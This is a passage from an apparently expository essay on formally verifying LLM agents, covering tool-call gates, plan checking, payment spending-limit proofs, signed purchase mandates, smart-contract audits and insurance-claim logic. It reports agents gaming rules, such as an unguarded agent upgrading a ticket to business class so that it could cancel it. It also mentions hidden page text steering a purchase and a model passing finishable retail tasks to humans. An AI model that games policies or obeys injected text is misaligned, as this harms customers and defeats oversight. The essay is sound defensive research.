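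Whether a gate helps also depends on what the agent gets wrong. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents procurement projects that required them to do each step once, in the right order, without repeating a finished step just because the user mentioned it. A model with 235 billion parameters completed 38% of projects correctly from the conversation alone and 55% with an accurate checklist. It completed 84% when it received an instruction at each turn, such as "already done", and 98% when a gate also refused wrong steps. The gate's advantage over instructions alone largely disappeared when the model reasoned before each turn.

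On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the same kind of gate raised that model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It did not help a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy and failed for other reasons. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due. When the gate enforced a model's judgement about this, the smaller agent did worse than with no gate. A gate should therefore enforce exact rules and not judgements like these.

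### A plan that skips a check

A gate that checks only the final call catches a skipped step late, when the agent may already have made ten calls on the wrong path. Kang and colleagues address this by tracking the agent's position in a workflow and telling it the next required step after each customer message. With this method, GPT-5.4 completed 62% of tasks on all four attempts, up from 42%, averaged over three domains. Most of the gain came from telecom troubleshooting, which has the most steps in a fixed order. But a language model does the tracking, and a blocked call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it.

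Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, has the agent write a plan and checks it with Dafny before any tool runs. Suppose a customer asks to cancel her flight and the agent writes this plan:

```
look up the reservation
hours = time since booking
if hours ≤ 24:  cancel the reservation
otherwise:      decline
```

The airline's policy says that the agent must first check that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights. As a specification:

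for every call cancel(r), an earlier call no_flights_flown(r) returned true

Dafny follows every path through the plan and logs the calls on each. On the path where the booking is at most 24 hours old, the log contains one cancellation but no check for flown flights. This violates the specification, so Soteria rejects the plan and tells the planner which rule it broke. The planner then has up to eight retries to pass. A tester could easily miss this mistake, because few people have already flown on a ticket they bought that day.

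Soteria also checks that every call meets its tool's requirements and that the plan can't get stuck. If the plan's only conditions had been "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", the agent would have had no next step for a booking exactly 24 hours old.

Checking a plan can also cover some rules that a gate can't enforce, such as Soteria's rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. Dafny can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes this step. The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each proposed call against the specification and looks for unmet obligations at the end.

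The agent can normally depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. For example, if the customer also asks about another reservation, the agent can look it up. Soteria has a strict mode that would block the lookup because it isn't in the plan.

Dantas and colleagues noted that agents that plan as they go lack guarantees before execution, a gap that Soteria partly fills. In a conversation, Soteria requires a new plan after each customer message. Its proofs assume that the tools behave as described, and the plans can't contain loops.

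He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark that includes work with files and documents. With Soteria, conformance (the share of tasks with no violation) was 100% for every model, while the best result for any other method was 93%. In every case, Soteria also completed more tasks without a violation than the best alternative, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

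| | Airline: completed | Airline: completed safely | Retail: completed | Retail: completed safely | Toolathlon: completed | Toolathlon: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 64.0% | 52.0% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 27.9% | 9.3% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 18.6% | 18.6% |

On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced the total number of tasks completed, because the unguarded agent finished many of its tasks by breaking rules.

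The proofs contributed less than the runtime monitor. The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Verifying the plans raised safe success from 44% to 46% for GPT-5.4-mini, a difference of one task, and left it at 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding ready-made plans for common procedures raised these figures to 50% and 38%. The runtime monitor then raised them to 60% and 62% and brought conformance to 100%. AgentSpec, which monitors calls without a plan, achieved 50% and 36%, so combining a plan with a monitor appears to work better than using either alone.

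Even that is uncertain for the cheaper models. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 without a guard to about $0.80. It added little delay, with a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model.

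### What 100% conformance measures

Soteria's monitor refuses any call that would break the specification, and the researchers measured conformance by counting the runs that broke that same specification. A working monitor will therefore always score 100% on rules that forbid calls, whatever those rules are. The score is more informative about obligations, such as reading a file back, because a monitor can't force the agent to meet them.

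Conformance is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed the airline's actual policy. Its value as evidence depends on how accurately the 98 formulas express that policy. He and colleagues wrote the formulas with a language model's help and then checked them clause by clause. While auditing the results, they corrected some formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones. Leaving known mistakes in place would have been worse, but they then used the same tasks both to repair the rules and to test them, so new tasks could well reveal more errors.

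In a run without a guard, an agent upgraded a ticket to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full credit, but He and colleagues say that the policy doesn't permit this. Their own formula might not prevent it, however. The formula allows a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed a business-class cabin, so an agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and checked for flown flights would apparently satisfy it.

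Agent-C's 100% result has the same limitation. Its refund rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", but the policy requires an existing gift card. Unless the refund tool separately checks the card, a refund to somebody else's card would count as conformant.

A score against separately written rules would be more convincing. The number of tasks completed is the better evidence for Soteria, because the benchmarks measure it without using Soteria's rules. With Opus, completion of retail tasks rose from 53.5% to 90.4%, a gain too large to dismiss even though the benchmark can count a forbidden shortcut as a success.

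### When refusing does harm

Refusing a call is safe only if the system can stay in its current state. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose a supplier changes banks. The invoice agent cancels the payment scheduled to the old account and proposes one to the new account, but the gate blocks the new payment because nobody has confirmed the account. The supplier then isn't paid, even though each decision followed the rules.

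The best remedy is to check the whole sequence before its first irreversible step. For example, the gate could require the confirmation before it lets the agent cancel the old payment. When that isn't possible, the company needs a way to undo the earlier step, such as restoring the old payment, and the gate has to allow it.

We can state this as a property to verify alongside the usual safety rule:

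for every state s the system can reach, some fallback b exists such that the gate allows b in s, and b leads to a safe state

A model checker can search for states with no permitted fallback. For most invoices, the fallback can be to put the invoice on hold and notify a manager. This moves no money, and the gate can always allow it. Ordinary code should carry out the fallback, so that it doesn't depend on the agent that has just made a mistake.

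The right fallback depends on why the gate refused.

| Reason for refusal | Fallback |
|---|---|
| An approval is missing | Tell the agent which approval it needs and hold the invoice |
| The approvals database is down, or the solver runs out of time | Hold the invoice, retry, and alert a person before the due date |
| The payment would exceed the monthly limit | Send it to someone with authority to raise the limit |
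| An earlier step has already taken effect | Undo that step, or have a person finish the procedure |
| Waiting could itself cause injury or damage | Hand control to a separate protective system |

Retries also need a limit. In the verifier-tax study, the system accepted the agent's last proposal after three refusals in a row. This happened in 28 runs, only one of which succeeded. The checker gave the same reason for each refusal, so more retries probably wouldn't have helped. After the last refusal, a payment gate should hold the payment and alert a person.

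But handing tasks to people is expensive, and agents can do it too often. Without a guard, Opus 4.6 made the required change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one, and it passed 23 tasks to a human. In one of these, it had already identified the customer, the order and the product, and only had to make the exchange. When given Soteria's plan, it made the required change every time. A company should therefore count unnecessary escalations as well as violations.

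## Verifying an agent that makes payments

Payments suit formal proof better than most things agents do, because many payment rules are arithmetic and a gate can usually hold a payment while somebody checks it. Even the simplest rule, a spending limit, is easy to get wrong.

### A spending limit and its proof

The earlier proof about a monthly limit compared each new payment with the money already spent, as if payments were instantaneous. A real bank may take days to complete one, and during that time the money is neither spent nor free to spend again. The gate therefore keeps two totals: S for money that has left the account, and R for money reserved for payments in progress. If the limit is L, the invariant is

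S + R ≤ L

Three operations change the totals. Each works on a hold, which is a record of the amount reserved for one payment.

```
authorise(id, a): if a > 0, id is new and S + R + a ≤ L,
                  open hold id for a and add a to R
settle(id):       if hold id is open for a,
                  close it, subtract a from R and add a to S
release(id):      if hold id is open for a,
                  close it and subtract a from R
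```

The gate authorises a payment before sending it to the bank. It settles the hold when the bank confirms the payment and releases it when the bank rejects it. To prove the invariant, we check the starting state and each operation:

```
start:      S = 0 and R = 0, so S + R ≤ L
authorise:  the new total is S + R + a, which the condition keeps within L
settle:     (S + a) + (R − a) = S + R, so the total stays the same
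release:    S + (R − a) is less than S + R
```

The inequality alone isn't enough, however. Suppose the programmer forgot to check that a hold is open before closing it. The limit is 10,000 euros, and the gate has reserved 6,000 for invoice A and 3,000 for invoice B. A fault then releases the hold on A twice. R falls from 9,000 to −3,000, so the gate will authorise another 13,000. Once that payment and B have settled, the company has spent 16,000 euros. But S is 16,000 and R is −6,000, so S + R is 10,000 and the invariant still holds.

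To rule this out, we also have to prove that R equals the sum of the open holds. With the check in place, every operation preserves this equality, because it changes R by the amount of the hold it opens or closes. Holds are always positive, so R can't be negative and S can't exceed L.

### Two requests at the same time

The Cedar policy described earlier could overspend if two checks used the same old total. This gate can overspend in the same way unless each operation is atomic, meaning that nothing else can change the totals between its check and its update. For example, if two requests for 6,000 euros arrive together, with the same 10,000 euro limit and nothing yet spent, both could pass the check and bring the total to 12,000 euros.

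```
separate steps:  A reads 0 and passes;  B reads 0 and passes;  both pay: 12000
atomic steps:    A reserves 6000;  B finds 6000 + 6000 > 10000 and gets a refusal
```

Two requests each read the total and then write a reservation, and these four steps can happen in six orders. In four of them, both requests read the old total and the company overspends. A tester who sends one request after the other will see only the two safe orders, while a model checker would try all six. Programmers usually make the read and write atomic with a database transaction or a lock, so the database becomes part of the trusted base.

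If the connection drops after the gate has sent a payment, the gate can't determine whether the bank made the payment. It should keep the hold open until the bank gives a definite answer, because releasing it could let the agent spend the same 6,000 euros again. The final amount can also exceed the authorised one, for example when a hotel adds a minibar bill, so the gate needs to reserve the most that the payee can charge.

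### Payments that the limit allows

A 6,000 euro payment can satisfy the invariant and still be a mistake.

| Mistake | A further rule that could catch it | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | The account matches the supplier's confirmed details | An employee confirmed a fraudster's account |
| False invoice | The invoice matches an order and a delivery record | Someone forged the delivery record |
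| Duplicate instruction | Each invoice number can open only one hold | The supplier sent the same bill under a new number |
| Unwanted purchase | The buyer approved these exact items | The buyer clicked "approve" without reading |

We could prove that the gate enforces each of these extra rules, but each depends on a record that somebody else made. Loose rules can also let through payments the user never asked for, as happened in the NOMOS banking tests when a gate accepted any familiar recipient. For purchases, the payment industry's main answer is to have the user sign a record of what she wants.

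### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built around mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a linked Payment Mandate for the money, and explains how to use both as evidence in a dispute. A mandate can be open, recording the user's constraints before the agent has chosen anything, or closed, authorising one final checkout.

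Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to 120 euros by Friday. In simplified form, her mandates might be:

```
open:    running shoes, size 42, price ≤ 120, expires Friday
closed:  Model X road shoes, size 42, price 119, from shop Y
```

Ana signs the open mandate with a secret key. According to Eco, a payments company, the closed mandate is signed either with her own key or with one she has authorised her agent to use. Anyone with the matching public keys can check that the signatures are genuine and that the purchase fits the constraints. If the shop changes 119 euros to 190, the signature no longer matches. If Ana later denies agreeing to spend up to 120 euros, the shop can produce the mandate.

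Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants tell approved agents from other bots, as TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* explains. This complements AP2, which doesn't establish who the agent is. Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is still a draft, at version 0.1.

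The signatures can all be valid even when the purchase doesn't reflect what Ana wanted. She may have wanted shoes for muddy trails and not thought to mention it. Another shop may have had the same pair for 85 euros, while hidden text on shop Y's page led the agent to buy there. A thief may have signed everything on Ana's unlocked phone. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, a post on Google's developer forum, therefore claims too much when it describes the signed record as "non-repudiable proof of intent". Mastercard's draft more carefully describes its credentials as evidence that the agent acted within the scope the user delegated.

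Having Ana sign each closed mandate herself would remove much of the gap, because she would see the road shoes before paying. AWS does something similar in AgentCore payments, its payment service for agents. According to The Paypers' *AWS adds agent checkout via AgentCore payments*, the buyer must approve the exact items and the total, and the service keeps a signed record that the agent can't alter. Approving each purchase is practical for shoes, but not for an agent that makes thousands of tiny payments for data overnight. *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes an alternative, in which a person sets limits in advance on the recipient, the size of each payment, the total budget and the expiry date.

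A signature also stays valid when someone submits the same mandate twice. Unless the mandate allows repeat purchases, the gate has to record that the agent has used it. The gate can do this by using the mandate's number as the hold's identifier.

### What "authorised" means in law

The law has its own definition of an authorised payment, which often determines who bears a loss. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers wire transfers and many other payments between businesses.

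Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave someone her card or access code, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. The official commentary applies this exception even when the person exceeds the authority she gave them. If Ana lends a friend her card to spend $50 and he spends $500, she is liable for all $500.

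It isn't clear how this applies to an AI agent. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so a court might treat the agent's transfer as made by Ana or by the company that runs the agent. Either way, if she gave the agent her credentials, she could well have to pay for a purchase outside her limits.

Article 4A says that a payment order is authorised if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a signature. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the order is effective "whether or not authorized". The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order didn't come through the customer's people or systems, which would be hard if the customer's own agent had sent it.

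The legal and formal definitions can therefore disagree in either direction.

| What happened | The gate's rules | The law |
|---|---|---|
| A thief signs a mandate on Ana's phone and buys a $100 watch | Allow it | Unauthorised under Regulation E |
| Ana's agent gets round the gate and spends $500 instead of $50 | Forbid it | Probably authorised, because she gave the agent access |
| A clerk copies the company's signing key and sends an order straight to the bank | Never apply, because the gate doesn't see the order | Effective under Article 4A if the bank followed the agreed procedure |

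Article 4A also requires the bank to have complied with any written agreement or instruction that restricts which payment orders it may accept. A company can therefore give a $10,000 limit legal force against the bank by including it in such an agreement, whereas setting the limit only in its own gate does not bind the bank. Article 4A also covers wrong payees, excessive amounts and duplicate payments. The sender need not pay for the error if it followed an agreed error-detection procedure and the bank would have caught the mistake by following it too.

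### A Lean protocol for trading agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a more ambitious gate for financial agents. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, translates it into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, the gate treats the statement "this trade satisfies every rule" as a conjecture, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean accepts a proof.

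The paper claims to provide "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" within microseconds. It links to code and a demonstration but reports no experiments, so Rashie has no measured error rate for the translations yet. The paper also gives no theorem about the gate as a whole. The first planned step is a trial in which the system would check trades after they happen and people would compare its verdicts with their own.

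The 5-microsecond figure is the average time Cedar's Lean model took to evaluate one access request in AWS's tests. Running that model is a different task from finding and checking a proof about a trade. Rashie's gate may be fast for simple arithmetic, but the AWS figure doesn't establish that.

Lean can't detect a mistranslated rule, as the interwhen example showed. One of the paper's sample rules is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." The 10% could apply to each trade or to the day's trades together. If the firm starts the day with 1 million euros and the translator applies the limit to each trade, always using the morning's figure, ten trades of 100,000 euros can use up all the capital. Rashie identifies the translation as the system's main vulnerability, since an attacker who manipulates it could get a forbidden trade approved. He proposes linking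 financial terms to Lean symbols in a fixed table and removing outside text before the translator sees it.

As a last defence, he would run the agent's tools in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the computer it runs on. He argues that this would trap even an attacker who got past the translator. The sandbox protects the firm's computers but not its money, because approved trades have to leave it to reach the market, and a fraudulent trade with a valid proof would leave the same way.

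The legal argument is weak as well. The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage their risks and to keep those controls under their "direct and exclusive control". Rashie argues that a filter which stops 99.9% of bad trades fails the exclusive control requirement. But that requirement seems to concern who runs the filter, not how accurate it is, and "reasonably designed" is a much lower standard than mathematical certainty.

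Checking each trade against exact rules is a sound idea, and Cedar shows that engineers can prove properties of such a checker. For a capital limit, though, a short program with the proof above would do the same job without running a theorem prover on every trade.

### Solv Labs: a record of every check

*Pay with confidence* (Duffy and Shadab, 2026) describes a system that already handles payments. Solv Labs built it on AgentCore payments with a partner, ICME Labs. Duffy runs Solv Labs, Shadab co-founded ICME, and they wrote the post with AWS staff, so it is the vendors' own account.

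Before a payment goes through, Solv's policy engine compares it with the customer's policy and returns "allow" or "review". ICME's software, which builds on AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the check ran correctly. An auditor can verify this proof without seeing the policy or payment details. A separate program signs the whole record inside a Nitro Enclave, an isolated part of an AWS server, and the signature shows which version of the program produced it. Another component calculates a risk score. AgentCore then applies a spending limit, and Coinbase settles the payment on a blockchain. The whole process takes less than four seconds, including less than one second for the checks.

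An auditor would want both the zero-knowledge proof and the proof of S + R ≤ L. The zero-knowledge proof covers a single check on a single payment, and it would be just as valid if the policy allowed something foolish. The proof of S + R ≤ L covers every payment the gate will ever handle, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the company actually ran that gate on a given day.

The record shows which policy the system applied to each payment, and with what result. This is useful in a dispute, where companies otherwise have to rely on general statements about their controls. Duffy and Shadab make clear that the record doesn't show that the agent's decision was wise, that the payee is solvent or that the policy is correct.

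There is much less evidence that the system stops bad payments. The payments it has processed were all marked "allow" or "review". Solv has built the path that refuses a payment, but the post mentions only unit tests of it, which check individual pieces of code. The post doesn't include the number of payments, the share sent for review or the error rate. The risk scores still need to be calibrated against real outcomes. AgentCore's spending limit applies to each session, so an agent that can open ten sessions, each with a 1,000 euro limit, could spend 10,000 euros unless the policy engine keeps a total across sessions.

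### Smart contracts and the Balancer loss

Smart contracts probably have the longest record of formal proofs about money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out according to its code. The code is usually public, the balances are visible, and anyone can try to steal the funds. Several companies specialize in proving properties of these programs, so we can look at what happened to the contracts they checked.

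Balancer is an exchange whose users put tokens into shared pools and receive shares in return. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained more than $100 million from pools in its second version, across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives a higher estimate of over $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

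The cause was a rounding error. For some trades, the code rounded an amount down when it should have rounded up, so the trader paid slightly too little. The difference was normally negligible, but the attackers shrank a pool's balances until it became significant, and then profited from it.

Certora, a company that sells formal verification, had worked on these pools in 2022. Its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the main properties the company proved then and the ones it now wishes it had proved.

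| Property | Proved in 2022? |
|---|---|
| Users' shares never add up to more than the total number of shares | Yes |
| Nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool | Yes |
| Swapping one token for another and back never yields a profit | No |
| No operation reduces the value of a share | No |

An example shows why the first two properties didn't help. Suppose a pool has 1,000 shares and 1,000 euros of assets, and a trader takes out one euro more than he pays in. There are still 1,000 shares and nobody has created a new one, so both proved properties hold. But each share is now worth 0.999 euros, which violates the last property in the table. The trader can repeat this until the pool is nearly empty.

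The proofs were correct, but they restricted the creation of shares and not the amount of money that could leave through a trade. Certora had also replaced some of the pool's mathematics with a simpler model to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors. Even if Certora had tried to prove a limit on the money leaving through a trade, it might have needed a more exact model to find the fault.

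Trail of Bits came close to finding the flaw in October 2021, when it reported a related rounding problem in a different type of Balancer pool. It couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the problem and marked its severity "undetermined". In September 2022 the firm reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but the mathematics library was out of scope. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) say that their company, OpenZeppelin, audited only versions that predated the flaw. The programmers had noticed that they were rounding everything in the same direction, and wrote in a code comment that they expected the effect to be minimal.

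Balancer had been audited by three firms and formally verified, but a depositor would have learned very little about this risk from knowing that. But nobody can count the thefts that proofs have prevented, so we can't judge how well proofs work overall from one failure. Certora and Trail of Bits both found that Balancer's third version, with a simpler design and explicit rounding rules, didn't have the flaw. Certora proved the swap-and-return property for that version too, but only on a simplified pool, because the full system was too complex for its prover.

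The spending gate could fail in much the same way. Agents often pay less than a cent or two at a time for data. Suppose each payment is 1.4 cents and the gate rounds it down to 1 cent. After a million payments, the gate has recorded 10,000 euros and the agent has spent 14,000. The invariant still holds for the recorded numbers. The gate should round up, or count in units small enough that it never has to round. The proof should also use the same arithmetic as the running program.

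Trail of Bits also recommends secondary controls, such as limits on how fast money can leave and a way to pause the system. These would reduce the damage from flaws that nobody has thought of, since proving known properties doesn't guarantee protection against them.

### Compensating the customer instead

The Agentic Risk Standard, described earlier, instead handles risk without proof. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that safeguards can never remove all risk from a system that behaves randomly, so customers need a contract that pays them when the system fails. For similar reasons, builders offer performance bonds and online marketplaces hold buyers' payments in escrow.

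The standard divides jobs by what the customer has to hand over before she can check the result. If an agent makes slides for her, she risks only the fee, so escrow is enough. An agent that exchanges currency needs her money first, so the standard adds collateral and an underwriter. A signed agreement sets out the task, the deadlines and the test for success. Software then allows only certain steps at each stage. For example, nobody can release the fee before the evaluation.

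Unlike a gate, an evaluator can use facts that emerge after the payment, such as a complaint that the goods never came, and can compensate a customer for a wrong payee or a false invoice that satisfied every rule. But somebody still has to define failure in advance. If Ana's agreement says "running shoes under 120 euros", she may get no compensation for her road shoes.

Pricing is harder because clean test runs only give an upper bound on the probability of failure. A fair premium is that probability multiplied by the average loss, plus a margin for costs and profit. If a failed currency exchange loses 20,000 euros on average, the 0.6% upper bound from 500 clean runs implies an expected loss of up to 120 euros per job. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the expected loss is only 20 cents. An underwriter who charges for a 120-euro loss may get no customers, but charging for 20 cents may lead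 to bankruptcy if failures are more common than assumed.

Hua and colleagues leave this calculation to whoever uses the standard, and their simulation takes its risk figures as given. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) criticises such proposals for treating the loss model as outside the contract. Insurers don't seem to have solved the problem either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most agent risk currently falls under ordinary business policies that don't price it. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature controls for autonomous agents.

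A spending proof could make this insurance easier to sell. Hua and colleagues worry that the total loss from an agent is hard to bound in advance, but proving S + R ≤ L bounds it. If 1,000 companies use the same agent, each behind a gate with a 10,000 euro monthly limit, the companies can lose at most 10 million euros in total that month, even if a fraudster fools every copy on the same day. An underwriter can set aside that much without knowing how likely the fraud is, provided the gates work as proved and the agent has no other way to reach the money.

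## Verifying an agent that decides insurance claims

Unlike a payment gate, an insurer's agent can't treat refusal as the safe choice when a claim is in doubt, because refusing to pay for an operation or a cancelled holiday is a decision against the customer and may be wrong.

Suppose a travel policy covers trips that a customer cancels because a relative falls ill. The insurer deducts an excess of 100 euros and pays at most 2,000 euros. When Nora cancels a trip because her sister is ill, the agent has to answer three questions, and a proof helps with only two of them.

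| Part of the decision | Question | What a proof can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is Nora's sister ill? | Nothing, because someone has to look at the evidence |
| Coverage logic | Does the policy cover this reason for cancelling? | The answer follows from the formal contract and the recorded facts |
| Payout arithmetic | How much does Nora get? | The amount never exceeds her loss or the limit |

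The arithmetic is the easiest part:

payout = max(0, min(loss − 100, 2000))

An SMT solver can prove that this formula never pays more than the loss or more than 2,000 euros. If the policy also limits the total for a year, the proof about holds and spending limits also applies. For a loss of 3,000 euros, the formula deducts the excess before applying the limit and pays 2,000, while an insurer that applies the limit first pays 1,900. Both versions satisfy the proved property, so someone still has to find out which one the contract's wording requires.

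### Contracts as programs

A computable contract is a contract written as a program, so a computer can work out from a claim's facts whether the contract covers it. CodeX, a research centre at Stanford, has one called the Insurance Analyst, which experts wrote by hand for the university's student health plan. The usual alternative is to give a language model the contract's text along with each claim, which *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls policy-as-prompt.

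Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, compared the two on a simplified hospital policy and nine test claims. When answering directly, five of the seven models got seven claims right in every trial. One claim that these five always got wrong came from a police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service, but this injury happened off duty.

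The researchers then asked each model to translate the policy and the claims into Prolog, and six of the seven did worse than before. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" when it should have used "or". Under that translation, the policy would exclude an 85-year-old only if she had also been hurt doing something like firefighting.

Results improved greatly when the researchers gave the models a fixed list of the facts a claim can contain. Three of four models then produced translations that decided all nine claims correctly every time. But the researchers also supplied the claims already translated into those facts, so the perfect scores reflect only the coverage logic, not the reading of claims.

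Two longer sections of the Stanford plan, both on fertility treatment, were harder. OpenAI's o1 scored 95% and 87% on them, and the other models scored between 37% and 72%. One section requires women aged 39 or over to have had a hormone test within the past six months. GPT-4o left this condition out of its first translation, so a woman of 41 with a year-old test could have qualified. These models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

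A translator's deliberate omissions can matter as much. In one prompt, *Equitable Access to Justice* (2024) instructed the model to assume that the customer had signed the agreement and paid the premium. A program written under those assumptions can't detect that a policy has lapsed.

### How ATA decides a claim

Peer and Stabinger (2025), of the Austrian company Otera, describe a fuller version of this design in *ATA* (short for "Autonomous Trustworthy Agents"). The system has two parts.

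The first part runs once for each contract. A language model lists the kinds of things the contract is about, such as persons, and the conditions it mentions, such as `is_sick` and `is_relative`. Each condition comes with a definition in English, because contracts often redefine ordinary words. One contract might not count cousins as relatives. The model then writes rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the claim is covered", and experts can check the rules against the contract and correct any mistakes.

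The second part runs for every claim. A smaller model reads the customer's text, lists the people in it, and checks separately whether each condition applies to them. A theorem prover then looks for a situation in which all the rules and facts are true but the claim isn't covered. If there is none, the claim is covered, and the prover can list the rules and facts used in the proof. The search always finishes because each claim names only a limited number of people and things.

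Peer and Stabinger tested the system on 130 travel claims, 240 electronics claims and 230 dental claims, under contracts of 20 to 50 pages. The percentages are the share of claims decided correctly.

| | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash answering directly | 51.0% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| The same model with step-by-step reasoning | 65.9% | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| ATA with the contract as the model translated it | 72.9% | 74.0% | 88.6% |

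They then compared the travel contract with its translation, rule by rule, and corrected what they found. Accuracy rose from 72.94% to 87.17%. Three kinds of correction contributed almost equally:

- Adding clauses that the model had left out raised accuracy by 4.71 percentage points.
- Adding conditions that the rules needed but the vocabulary lacked raised it by 4.82 points.
- Giving ambiguous conditions a more precise definition raised it by 4.70 points.

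The correction appears to matter more than the logic. This table shows travel results for four models. The direct answers used reasoning where the model supported it.

| Model | Answering directly | ATA, uncorrected | ATA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.88% | 72.94% | 87.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.50% | 70.59% | 83.53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.53% | 70.24% | 80.25% |
| GPT-5 | 68.75% | 70.59% | 84.71% |

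Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on its own than inside the uncorrected system. With corrected rules, every model did better inside the system than on its own, but only the system had the benefit of a person's careful reading of the contract. Nobody tested how well the models would do on their own if the same person rewrote the unclear clauses for them.

Peer and Stabinger made the corrections themselves. They say they used no examples from the test data, which is the right precaution, but a claims expert who hadn't built the system might have found fewer of the mistakes, or different ones. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. No whole number of correct answers out of 130 gives the reported 72.94%, but 62 out of 85 does, so the test may have used fewer claims than the paper states.

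A study of health coverage also suggests that logic by itself doesn't make decisions more accurate. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) asked whether seven health plans covered each of 814 medical procedures. Rules that a model wrote from the plans were right 87% of the time, while models that read the relevant passages directly were right 92% to 94% of the time.

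The researchers prefer the rules because they are traceable and cost far less to run. They estimate that GPT-5-mini costs 44 cents per procedure and the rules about a fifth of a cent. The GPT-5-mini figure looks much too high, since 44 cents would buy 1.76 million tokens (pieces of text) of input at the price they quote, and the model reads at most ten passages. Traceability is still a real advantage, because a reviewer may have to explain a denial. In the researchers' design, a person always makes the final decision.

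### Valid proofs of wrong answers

Even with the corrected contract, accuracy was 87.17%, so about one decision in eight was wrong. The theorem prover made no mistakes, as far as anyone knows. Each decision followed logically from the rules and the recorded facts, but some of those were false or incomplete.

Peer and Stabinger don't report how many of the remaining errors come from the rules and how many from the facts, but accuracy with human corrections fell from 87.17% to 76.19% when they replaced the model that reads the claims with a smaller one. If the rules stayed the same, misread claims caused the whole drop.

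They also emphasise that the system gave identical answers whenever they repeated the test. That helps an insurer measure the effect of a change, but it also means that rerunning a misread claim won't correct the error.

For example, Nora writes in her claim letter that she cancelled her trip because her sister Ines has pneumonia. The model that reads the letter records the cancellation and the illness but misses the word "sister".

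```
rule:   if cancelled and ill and relative, then covered
facts:  cancelled = true, ill = true
can covered be false?   yes: relative = false
```

The prover correctly finds that these facts don't establish coverage, because the person with pneumonia could be a stranger. But ATA labels a claim "not covered" whenever the prover finds a counterexample, even though a counterexample shows only that the recorded facts don't prove coverage. ATA therefore denies Nora's claim because the language model left out the word that gave the relationship. If the model had recorded it, the prover would have found no counterexample and ATA would have approved the claim.

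Peer and Stabinger let an insurer send claims to a person under chosen conditions, including when a claim fails. A person would then see Nora's claim, but it would be in the same queue, and have the same label, as claims that the contract plainly excludes.

### Three outcomes instead of two

A second solver query fixes this. The rule must also state when a claim is *not* covered, so its "if" becomes "if and only if", written as an equals sign.

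```
rule:   covered = cancelled and ill and relative
facts:  cancelled = true, ill = true
can covered be false?   yes: relative = false
can covered be true?    yes: relative = true
```

The two answers together give the result.

| Can "covered" be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Proved covered: pay |
| No | Yes | Proved excluded: deny, with reasons |
| Yes | Yes | Undetermined: a fact is missing, so a person decides |
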